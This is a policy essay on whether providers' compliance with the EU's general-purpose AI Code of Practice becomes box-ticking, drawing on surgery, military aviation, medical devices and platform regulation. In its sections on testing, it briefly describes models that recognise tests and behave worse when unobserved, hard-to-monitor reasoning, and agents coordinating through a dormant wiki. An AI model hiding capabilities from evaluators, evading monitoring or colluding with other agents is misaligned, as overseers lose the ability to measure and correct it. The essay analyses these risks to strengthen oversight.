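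In November, two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, signed an open letter to EU leaders with researchers and campaign groups. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests by using the rest of its powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

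The second request is more useful because the Commission already has the legal power to test a model, and repeating one evaluation would show whether a provider's published result holds up. The AI Office could start with a test whose result determined whether a model was released, and run it with better tools and more time than the provider used.

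## How can following a code become box-ticking?

Following a code becomes box-ticking when it is easier to produce the evidence a regulator expects than to find out how dangerous a model is. Even a safety team acting in good faith, with three weeks left before a launch, will tend to run the tests it already has and fill in the required sections of the Model Report. It may never ask whether those tests measure the right thing.

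Recital (i) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) guards against box-ticking by committing signatories to interpret every measure in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A provider that follows the wording of a measure in a way that defeats this objective has therefore not followed the Code. But the AI Office can rely on the recital only if it notices that a provider has done this.

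### Power and Edelman on compliance

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). From the 1980s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not easily judge whether a surgeon operated well, so they checked whether the hospital had a quality-control system and whether its records showed that the system was running. A hospital could therefore pass its audit even if its surgery was poor.

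An organisation may keep the audit apart from its real work, so that one office produces the records and everyone else carries on as before. Power called this decoupling. The audit may also change the work, which Power called colonisation. Teachers, for example, might drop a useful exercise because it leaves nothing to put on file. In an AI company, a compliance team might write the Model Report while other managers set the release date without reading it. Evaluators might also replace open-ended testing, which produces messy notes, with question sets that produce a score.

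Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how courts treat employers' compliance systems. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on preventing it, and they responded with anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges increasingly treated the mere presence of these structures as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. The article calls this legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates come to shape what the law means.

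The sample consists of court opinions, so it can't show whether the policies reduced discrimination. The more relevant finding for AI is that judges deferred most when the people suing had little power, and when the case depended on features of an organisation that a judge could not observe. The AI Office is in a similar position when it must estimate the probability of an attack that has never happened, and the people the attack might harm take no part in the discussion. But unlike a judge, who could not rerun a hiring decision, the AI Office can test the model itself.

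### Available tests stand in for the risk

Public benchmarks are cheap to run and produce a score that can go straight into a report, so providers may be tempted to use them even when they don't measure the risk. Measure 3.2 guards against this by requiring evaluation methods that are appropriate for the model and the risk. Appendix 3.1 also requires the results to fairly indicate how the model behaves outside the test.

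In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how much of what the Code lists is covered by popular benchmarks. They checked public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks these companies used. They chose five, leaving out tests of coding and mathematics, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions by subject experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. More than half come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and most of the rest come from BBQ, which tests for social bias.

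A language model then sorted each question by what it tested, using the Code's lists of capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). The study used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final Code has 14 and 10. A question could count towards several categories. To choose a model for the sorting, the researchers had experts label 597 questions and compared three models' labels with the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

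On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, and only five tested its autonomy. The researchers also grouped the capabilities and propensities under the Code's four named risks.

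| Named risk | Share of all questions counted towards it | Questions on the most closely related capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons and materials |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

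The figure for manipulation is misleading. The researchers treated factual errors and social bias as components of manipulation, so an ordinary exam question counted as a test of manipulation if a wrong answer would be a made-up fact. Only about 0.3% of the questions tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive.

The sorting is also less certain for rare subjects than the kappa scores suggest. With 31 cyber questions among 194,955, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them on average, so the experts' labels could tell us almost nothing about whether Gemini classifies such questions correctly. The paper also gives both 104,640 and 106,680 as the number of questions on making things up. MMLU's 115,700 questions appear to include almost 100,000 meant for training, whereas the test on which companies report their scores has about 14,000. Even allowing for these problems,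 the benchmarks are still inadequate for assessing self-replication or help with weapons, because nobody designed them to test for either.

The study is weaker evidence about what companies do. Prandi and colleagues left out specialised tests, including the SecureBio benchmark that their review found OpenAI and Anthropic using, and they acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from outside evaluators. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a provider can't assess systemic risk with general public benchmarks alone.

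Better public tests now exist. For cyber offence, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* compares three evaluations in which a model must find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run and shows the model the piece of code that contains a planted flaw. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions and covers more kinds of task. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A model that fails HonestCyberEval is unlikely to manage a real attack, but passing is only a weak sign of danger because the model gets so much help.

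The article also proposes that an informative evaluation should be realistic, sensitive to differences in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A reviewer at the AI Office could check a Model Report against these criteria without running any tests, because the report must describe the tasks and the scoring and include samples of inputs and outputs. If a provider offered a multiple-choice quiz as evidence about laboratory skills, the mismatch would be obvious. Unsuitable tests are probably the easiest failure to detect from a report.

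### Tests run too weakly

Even a well-chosen test will underestimate a model's capabilities if the testers don't try hard to elicit them. The Code's elicitation rules in Appendix 3.2 are meant to prevent this.

Putting more effort into a test, such as allowing more attempts, can change the result considerably. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The 67% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can easily check whether a result works, for example by running a piece of malicious code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' published practice with Appendix 3.2. It records some good practice, such as results over five attempts in weapons-related tests and flexible computing limits in cyber tests.

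Testers also have to decide how to treat refusals, because a model trained to decline dangerous requests may look incapable of tasks it could complete. For example, if a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 25 and refuses 35, its 40% completion rate may understate its capability.

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% |
| Leave them out | 62% |
| Count them as successes | 75% |

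Martino Lena reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. This is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one. A company that counted refusals as failures might keep the same model below a risk tier. Testing a version of the model without trained refusals would remove most of the guesswork about its abilities.

The Model Report must describe how the testers drew out the model's abilities and what access and resources they had, so the AI Office could spot a crude shortcut such as a single attempt per task. The random samples can also reveal faulty runs. If a software bug ruined 30% of the runs, five samples would include at least one ruined run 83% of the time, compared with 23% if the bug ruined only 5% of the runs. But the samples can't show what better testers would have achieved, so finding that out requires testing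 the model again.

### Models that recognise a test

More effort in testing may not help if the model can detect that it is being tested. The Code lists this ability among the possible sources of systemic risk, and the rules in Appendix 3.2 also cover sandbagging.

Fine-tuning can often bring out an ability that a model is hiding, because success is easy to recognise and reward. It is harder to find out how a model tends to behave when it thinks nobody is testing it. Suppose testers stage 200 situations in which a model could misuse its access to a company's files. The model recognises 180 of them as tests and behaves well in all of those, but misuses its access in two of the other 20. The misuse rate across all 200 situations is 1%, but the rate that matters for real use is 10%.

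One way to notice that a model suspects it is being tested is to read its written-out reasoning. But according to Martino Lena, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend) as the main safeguard, and promised not to accept any further loss of its ability to monitor reasoning.

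This makes a clean transcript weaker evidence, because a model could suspect a test without the monitoring detecting it. It doesn't prove that Astra recognised its tests or hid anything. OpenAI's reliance on alignment is also partly circular, since a company learns about a model's alignment largely from tests that the model might recognise.

Under Measure 7.5, a Model Report must include information about material changes such as reasoning that has become harder for people to read, so the AI Office should learn of the problem. It could also ask how often testers saw signs that the model suspected a test, and whether its behaviour changed when they made the tests more realistic. Neither the report nor a few sample transcripts can show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. This is the hardest testing flaw for a regulator to detect from documents.

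### The named risks become the whole list

Most of the four named risks have templates, tests and public examples, but finding any other risk depends on the provider's own search. A busy provider may therefore treat that search as a formality and conclude that no other risks qualify.

Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1.1 are meant to prevent this by making the provider draw on about a dozen further examples, ranging from economic security to animal welfare. A provider could still deal with each in a sentence or dismiss it as not specific to the most advanced models.

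*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives examples of harms that can be missed. It cites studies in which early language models associated Muslims with violence, and others in which CV-screening systems disadvantaged candidates because of their sex or race. A provider might argue that such harm comes from the finished product rather than the underlying model. If the AI Office accepted this, the problem might go unexamined at the stage where a fix would do the most good. This criticism of how the rules fit together seems fair, although a company that sells a hiring tool will have its own duties once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

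Interaction between models is a more worrying omission because the harm may grow as models become more capable. The Code lists collusion and conflict with other AI models as possible sources of risk, but Prandi and colleagues found no benchmark questions on either. OpenAI's agents later used a dormant wiki to message one another for two months. If a provider runs many agents at once but doesn't mention this kind of risk, it probably hasn't looked for it carefully.

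The AI Office can detect a careless search fairly well. The Model Report must describe how the provider looked for other risks, and officials can compare reports from several companies. If five providers discuss coordination between agents and one does not, officials can easily question the omission. Comparison does not help if every provider overlooks the same risk. However, Measure 2.1 also requires providers to take account of relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. The Office could therefore publish examples of neglected risks, though providers might then treat the longer list as complete.

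### Thresholds chosen so that the model passes

A provider can run excellent tests and still ensure that its model passes by choosing a high enough threshold or a small enough safety margin. The Code guards against this by requiring the provider to justify both choices, under Measures 4.1 and 7.2.

A provider will often have to approve its first Framework before the final tests, but it can update the Framework later, and no measure prevents it from changing the tiers once testing has begun. Suppose a company sets a tier at 30% on a test of planning laboratory work, and its model scores 34%. The team rereads the questions, decides they were easier than it had thought, and raises the tier to 40%. The team may be right, but it probably would not have looked at the questions so closely if the model had scored 26%.

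The AI Office has a good chance of detecting a change like this. Measure 1.3 requires a changelog that gives the date of each update and the reason for it. Officials can compare that date with the test dates, although they may have to ask for the test dates because the Code doesn't expressly require the Model Report to include them.

A threshold that was too generous from the start is much harder to detect, since the Code sets no figure of its own. Measure 4.1 offers one useful check by requiring the margin to take account of how accurate similar assessments have been. If a provider's last two models turned out to be more capable than its tests had suggested, and its margin hasn't grown, the AI Office has a specific reason to object. This check will become more useful as reports accumulate.

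### The text becomes a ceiling

A code can also discourage a provider from doing better than the text requires. This is most likely with the Code's few numbers, such as 20 days for testing and five random samples, because a manager under pressure will find it easy to defend meeting them exactly.

A provider that develops a better test can also lose business, because if the test reveals a danger that the usual one misses, the provider has to delay its model while its competitors release theirs. Familiar methods are safer for the provider too, since officials have already seen them in other companies' reports.

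Several clauses discourage box-ticking. Recital (f) encourages providers to advance the state of the art and recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better results more efficiently. Measure 10.1 formally requires providers to be able to justify their choice of method, whether they rely on best practice or something more innovative. Under Measure 7.6, a major improvement in evaluation methods can also be a reason to update a Model Report.

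The Code's definition of best practice allows the process Edelman and colleagues described. If providers all settle on the same modest test, that test becomes best practice under the definition. The main protection is the requirement to use at least the state of the art in evaluations, but it works only if officials follow outside research closely enough to notice when providers have fallen behind it.

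A Model Report is unlikely to reveal box-ticking, because it describes the methods a provider used but not the better ones that its staff proposed and its managers rejected. The AI Office could ask for those proposals or learn about them from a whistleblower.

### The case for a shared text

Even when providers follow a shared text without enthusiasm, it makes them easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute compared the published practices of eight developers against Appendix 3.2, and did the same for external testing in the *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Its comparison even includes Meta and three Chinese companies. Without a common list of requirements, each company could choose which subjects it was compared on. But their results are still hard to compare without a common test.

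The Code may also strengthen the position of safety staff. If a product manager wants to cut testing from four weeks to one, the head of safety can point out that the company has publicly committed to giving testers enough time and will have to tell the AI Office what resources they had. Measure 8.3 also treats freedom to challenge decisions about risk as a sign of a healthy culture. It is plausible that the Code helps safety staff in this way, but hard to verify because these disputes happen in private.

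Providers with the weakest safety practices probably gain the most from following the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with leading companies' existing commitments and practices. Where some companies already follow a measure, the Code requires little more of them and brings the others closer to their level.

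Free templates reduce the work further. METR released its August 2025 template into the public domain. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from November, also draws on California's SB 53, so a small company could use it as a starting point for both laws. A template also makes it easier to produce a framework without thinking, but a company that would otherwise have had no framework is still likely to discover some gaps while filling in the template.

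Box-ticking does more harm for some requirements than for others. Encrypting a model's parameters makes them harder to steal, even if the company does it only to comply. But a company that tests whether its model can help with a biological attack only because it has to may end up with a reassuring score and a false sense of security. The case for a shared code or standard is therefore much stronger for security and incident reporting than for measuring dangerous abilities.

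### Remedies and their costs

Asking providers for reasons only where a different choice could have changed the release decision would be a better remedy than requiring a reason for every choice. A provider could state which result would have delayed the release, and which tests it considered and then dropped. The Code already goes some way towards requiring a reason for every choice, but more reasons could just mean longer reports for a small team of officials to read. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that letting providers choose and justify their own measures invites divergent interpretations and complicates enforcement.

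Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of providers' safety decisions. The AI Office would list the steps in a model's life at which a provider has to make a judgement that science alone can't settle, such as how to count refusals. Providers would then record what they decided at each step and the principles behind it. They would still make their own decisions, but the AI Office could see where most companies agree and which ones are outliers. The first version could draw on documents that are already public.

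The taxonomy would be most useful for detecting generous thresholds and weak testing, because those often depend on choices buried in technical detail. But it would also be another form to fill in, and providers could copy whichever wording in one another's published answers attracts the fewest questions. The AI Office could reduce this risk by asking providers to report the effect of each choice as well as the reason for it. For example, a provider would report its score under each way of counting refusals.

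Fixing thresholds before testing is probably the easiest remedy. A provider would send the AI Office its tiers, its margin and the tests it will rely on before running them. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason. The main drawback is rigidity, since a test may turn out to have an unforeseen fault. Providers should therefore be able to change a threshold afterwards if they report the result under both the old and the new one. In the example of the laboratory test, the AI Office would see that the model failed at 30% and passed at 40%, and could judge the provider's explanation. Fixing a threshold in advance would not help if it was too generous from the start.

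Independent evaluators can detect weak tests because they have less reason to want the model to pass. They need time, money and deep access to the model. Deep access creates security risks, and few organisations are qualified. Access can also depend on a company's goodwill. Martino Lena recounts that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena also points out that extra experts still judge a model against standards that the provider has set. Outside evaluators are therefore better at correcting weak tests than lenient thresholds.

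Spot checks by the AI Office would help with more of these failures than any other remedy. If providers know that the AI Office may repeat any of their evaluations, they have a reason to do each one properly. The checks would take computing power and the time of scarce engineers, and could disrupt a provider's work. The AI Office could limit the burden by starting with tests that need few resources, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* suggests. A reassuring result would still prove little if the AI Office's testers were less skilled than the provider's.

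Regular revision is the obvious remedy when providers do no more than a code requires. But every revision gives providers a chance to lobby for weaker measures and makes them rebuild procedures they have only just put in place. New tests also make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, unless providers run the old and new tests together for a while. Under recital (i), signatories agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. The AI Office could therefore keep the Code current without reopening all of it, by issuing a short note each year on which evaluation methods it no longer considers state of the art.

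## Did codes and checklists improve safety in other fields?

Some codes and checklists did improve safety. A checklist has probably made surgery safer where teams actually used it, but high reported compliance has been a poor guide to whether a code or checklist helped. Surgery offers the best evidence because hospitals count deaths and complications. Military aviation, medical devices and online platforms each offer one well-documented case, which can show how a safety procedure fails but not how often.

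### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams in 2008. The team goes through it aloud before giving the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are physical safeguards, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the incision. Others require people to talk to each other, such as having everyone state their name and role and having the surgeon describe the critical steps ahead.

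Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania. Each hospital had a local investigator in charge, management support and a full-time data collector. The researchers also told each hospital where its existing practice fell short.

Ontario adopted checklists with much less supervision. Its health ministry required hospitals to report how often they used one, and it published the figures. It didn't require formal team training, although nearly all the hospitals ran an educational programme. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records to compare three months before hospitals adopted checklists with three months after.

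Neither study had a control group. A year later, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial in Norway. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another, in random order.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 2 hospitals in Norway |
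| Operations without the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Operations with the checklist | 3,955 | 106,370 | 2,263 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a fall of 20% to a rise of 3%. If the small fall in the table was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths for every 100,000 operations. But the study was large enough to rule out anything like the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

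Part of the gap comes from differences between the patients. In the first study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries' hospitals and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer countries' hospitals, where the drop could easily have been chance. Ontario is rich, and 61% of the operations there were outpatient procedures, so few patients were likely to die in the first place.

That doesn't explain why complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the first study's richer hospitals but barely changed in Ontario. Urbach and colleagues counted complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than data gathered by trained collectors, so they may have missed some improvement.

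In an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Harvard patient safety expert Lucian Leape wrote that the likely reason for the checklist's failure in Ontario was "that it was not actually used". The hospitals had reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 onwards. Leape pointed to a British study in which observed compliance was 55% for the checks before surgery and 9% for those afterwards.

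Leape also thought that three months was too short to see an effect. That argument is weaker, because Haynes and colleagues started collecting their second set of data in the first week of use. Urbach and colleagues also got similar results when they compared longer periods.

Later fieldwork makes it more plausible that Ontario's figures were wrong. Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, watched 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital that reported to Ontario's health ministry. Nurses often ticked every box in the electronic record before the team made the first cut. Teams rarely held the debriefing at the end of the operation, but its box was ticked in every record that nurses showed the researchers.

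The nurses had practical reasons for this. A manager would question anyone who left a box empty, and some nurses believed that the software wouldn't let them finish a chart without answering "yes". They also had to vouch for steps that surgeons led, and they had no authority over surgeons. The ministry collected only a percentage, which nobody audited. This evidence comes from one hospital between 2017 and 2019, so it can't establish what happened across the province in 2010, but the pressure to report high compliance already existed then.

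Alternatively, the first study may have overstated the benefit. Its teams knew researchers were studying them, and people often work more carefully when they know this (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not affect the result, but the teams without one still knew about the study.

The researchers' figures for individual hospitals give mixed evidence on whether the checklist itself reduced complications. At one hospital, proper use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of patients and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as a doctor would expect. At another, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That share didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, may have helped, or the cause may have been unrelated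 to the checklist.

The random order in the Norwegian trial makes it harder to attribute the fall to a general trend, so a real benefit is more likely. *Causal analysis of World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist implementation quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) further analyses data from one of the trial's hospitals and links better results to completing all three parts of the checklist. Surgical infections at that hospital fell from 7.4% to 3.6%.

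That link needs some caution because careful teams may both complete their checklists and have healthier patients for other reasons. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where deaths fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, and they attribute much of that pattern to this kind of selection. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery. *Safety of surgery*, an appraisal of meta-analyses, found that they agreed on fewer deaths and complications but that confidence in them should be "critically low".

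The surgical checklist seems to help teams that use all of it, but under Ontario's reporting rule, hospitals probably used it much less than they reported. An AI provider that follows the Code also reports largely on itself, and the employee who fills in the Model Report may have little power over the launch date, just as a nurse has little power over a surgeon.

The comparison with surgery is too favourable to AI in one respect. Doctors knew that antibiotics before an incision prevent infections long before checklists included them. Nobody has comparable evidence that a particular test for dangerous abilities prevents harm, so a provider could follow every step faithfully and still benefit less than a surgical team would.

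### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After new regulations in 2002, Britain's Ministry of Defence needed one for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that had already flown for 30 years. Contractors produced the safety case for the ministry in 2004 and 2005.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), later explained to an audience of nuclear engineers that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

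The safety case listed the danger as hazard H73. But according to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the contractors had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The aircraft kept flying even though H73 was one of these.

The head of the Ministry's project team later said that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". According to Army Technology, he accepted that the grade should have been higher, which would have led to further action.

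Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for so long. Drafting the safety case therefore became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", he wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

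The inquiry chapter reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13* also describes years of shrinking resources and growing demands, during which nobody tracked trends in fuel leaks. Data on leaks could have shown that "improbable" was the wrong grade.

The inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, but its finding about H73 doesn't depend on that, because the hazard was on the list and unresolved before the crash. Haddon-Cave also found that a significant proportion of the Ministry's other safety cases had faults such as excessive length. We can't learn from the inquiry how many accidents other safety cases prevented.

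Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases" rather than abolishing them outright, as Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, and set up an independent regulator for military aviation.

A Model Report resembles a safety case, since it centres on the provider's argument for going ahead. An AI company that has released a dozen models without a disaster may also come to believe that the next one is "safe anyway". That belief is even less justified than it was for the Nimrod, because a new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, whereas the aircraft had carried the same hot pipe for decades.

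The Nimrod case also shows why unfinished risk analysis should have consequences. If a provider's analysis of cyber offence ends with "further testing needed", the AI Office should treat the hazard as unresolved and ask the provider why the model is on the market.

Finding the hazard was the easier part of assessing the Nimrod's safety, because an engineer could look into the compartment and see fuel couplings next to a hot pipe. Inspecting a model's parameters does not reveal in the same way that it can plan a cyberattack.

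### What the certifier of PIP implants had to check

Under the EU's medical devices directive of 1993, a company that wanted to sell breast implants needed approval from a notified body, an organisation authorised to check manufacturers before their products go on sale. The manufacturer chose the notified body. European harmonised standards covered these implants, so a company that met the standards was presumed to conform to the directive.

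The French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to audit its quality system. In 2010, the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women had received its implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. PIP was insolvent by then, so the certifier was the obvious company to sue. According to Brick Court Chambers, she argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using an approved silicone, had TÜV Rheinland looked at them.

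The German Federal Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive had required. The EU court's ruling of 16 February 2017 in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (case C-219/15) divides the certifier's duties as follows.

| Step | Did the directive require it? |
|---|---|
| Auditing the manufacturer's quality system | Yes |
| Inspecting the factory unannounced | Not as a general duty |
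| Examining the implants themselves | Not as a general duty |
| Checking business records, such as invoices | Not as a general duty |
| Acting on evidence that a device may not comply | Yes |

The duty to act on evidence of a problem was of limited help, because some of the best evidence was in records that a certifier had no general duty to examine. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have done everything the directive routinely required without finding out what was inside an implant.

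The ruling did not clear TÜV Rheinland of all responsibility, although some news reports suggested it had. Bristows' *Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) points out that the Court saw protecting patients as a purpose of the certifier's role but left the certifier's liability towards them to national law. National courts had already disagreed about that liability. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whereas the German courts had until then all found that it was not.

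In the certifier's defence, PIP was committing fraud, and an audit of procedures is not designed to catch a company that lies about its raw materials. Unannounced visits to every manufacturer would also have been expensive. But the directive allowed TÜV Rheinland to make such visits and look more closely, though it imposed no general duty to do so. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices partly addressed this by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years.

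The AI Office is in a similar position, since it is allowed to test models but has no duty to do so routinely. If it only reads Model Reports, it will be checking what a provider says about its model, much as TÜV Rheinland checked what PIP said about its production.

An AI provider could similarly give an evaluator one version of a model and sell customers another with weaker safeguards. This could happen without fraud, because companies update models often and a late change can easily go unevaluated. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested version with that of the released one would be a simple check, like looking at the invoices for the silicone.

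The analogy is weaker on what to look for, because a laboratory can establish whether silicone is medical grade, but an evaluator with access to the right model may still fail to bring out its abilities.

### The EU's code on disinformation

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is the closest precedent for the Code on general-purpose AI. Large online platforms first adopted it in 2018 and signed a stronger version in 2022. It was voluntary, and its commitments included working with fact-checkers and regularly reporting what the platforms had done.

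The Code of Practice on Disinformation became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, on 1 July 2025. The DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The audit also covers compliance with any code of conduct they have signed.

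According to Interface's policy brief *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), following the code can now count as an appropriate way to reduce risk, but it doesn't create a presumption that a platform complies with the DSA. If the Commission invites a platform to take part and it refuses without explanation, the refusal may count against it. Signatories of the AI Code are in much the same legal position.

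Compliance was patchy while the code was voluntary. A peer-reviewed study, *But did they really?*, found that the reports platforms published in early 2023 were "only partly compliant". Descriptions often lacked detail or relevance, and in several cases figures were missing, incomplete or unreliable. The study also found claims that were doubtful or that others had already disproved.

*The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations, similarly found that platforms still didn't comply fully in the second half of 2024. Some were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years, while still presenting themselves as signatories. The network has a financial interest in those commitments, some of which fund its members' work, but the earlier study supports its general point.

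Some platforms seem to have promised less because the code was about to gain legal force. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok considerably scaled back their commitments as the code moved into the DSA. According to Interface, the main argument for withdrawing was that the audits would create legal risks. Interface also mentions the companies' closer relations with the US government, so politics probably contributed too. Twitter, now X, had already left the code in 2023.

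An auditor checks the commitments a platform has signed, so a platform can get a better result by dropping its hardest commitments, without changing what it does. Providers could use the same tactic with the AI Code, because they can sign individual chapters.

The audits so far provide little evidence about whether the disinformation code works. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors are including it for the first time in the 2025–2026 cycle. They started earlier with a related code on illegal hate speech. Five of the seven platforms that had signed that code included the results in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok had not yet included its commitments, and X did not report on them individually.

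DSA audits as a whole look more encouraging. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared the audit reports and found that outcomes had steadily improved, although content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. Better outcomes may mean that platforms have become safer, or that they have learned what auditors want to see. The second possibility is hard to rule out because there is no standard method for auditing compliance with the codes.

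The quality of the platforms' systemic-risk assessments is even harder to judge. Interface found that the DSA leaves terms such as "civic discourse" so vague that companies have to guess which risks are systemic and how to assess them, so their assessments are inconsistent. One platform might treat a coordinated campaign of false election stories as a systemic risk, while another treats it as a routine moderation problem. Auditors could find that both had completed an assessment, but readers couldn't compare the two.

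Interface also found no evidence so far on whether codes change how platforms behave or "remain box-ticking exercises". This is partly because the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) announced the signatories' first reports under the DSA only in March 2026. But the hate speech code dates from 2016, and its record isn't reassuring. Platforms' removal rate for reported content during monitoring periods rose at first, then levelled off and eventually fell.

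That code has one feature worth copying. Independent organisations report illegal posts to the platforms and record what happens, a method that CADE's *First results published under revised EU code on illegal hate speech* compares to "mystery shopping". This tests whether platforms review at least half of the reports within the promised time. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) presents these results alongside the platforms' own data, so readers can compare them. Platforms still dispute many cases, classifying reports as incorrect or as sent through the wrong channel, but these disputes are at least about what a platform did with a particular post.

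The same method would suit some of the AI Code's requirements. A tester could pose as an ordinary customer and try to get a model's help with a cyberattack, then compare the result with what the provider had told the AI Office about its safeguards. The method would work less well for loss of control, because the most worrying behaviour may occur inside the company, where no customer can see it.

### What separated success from failure

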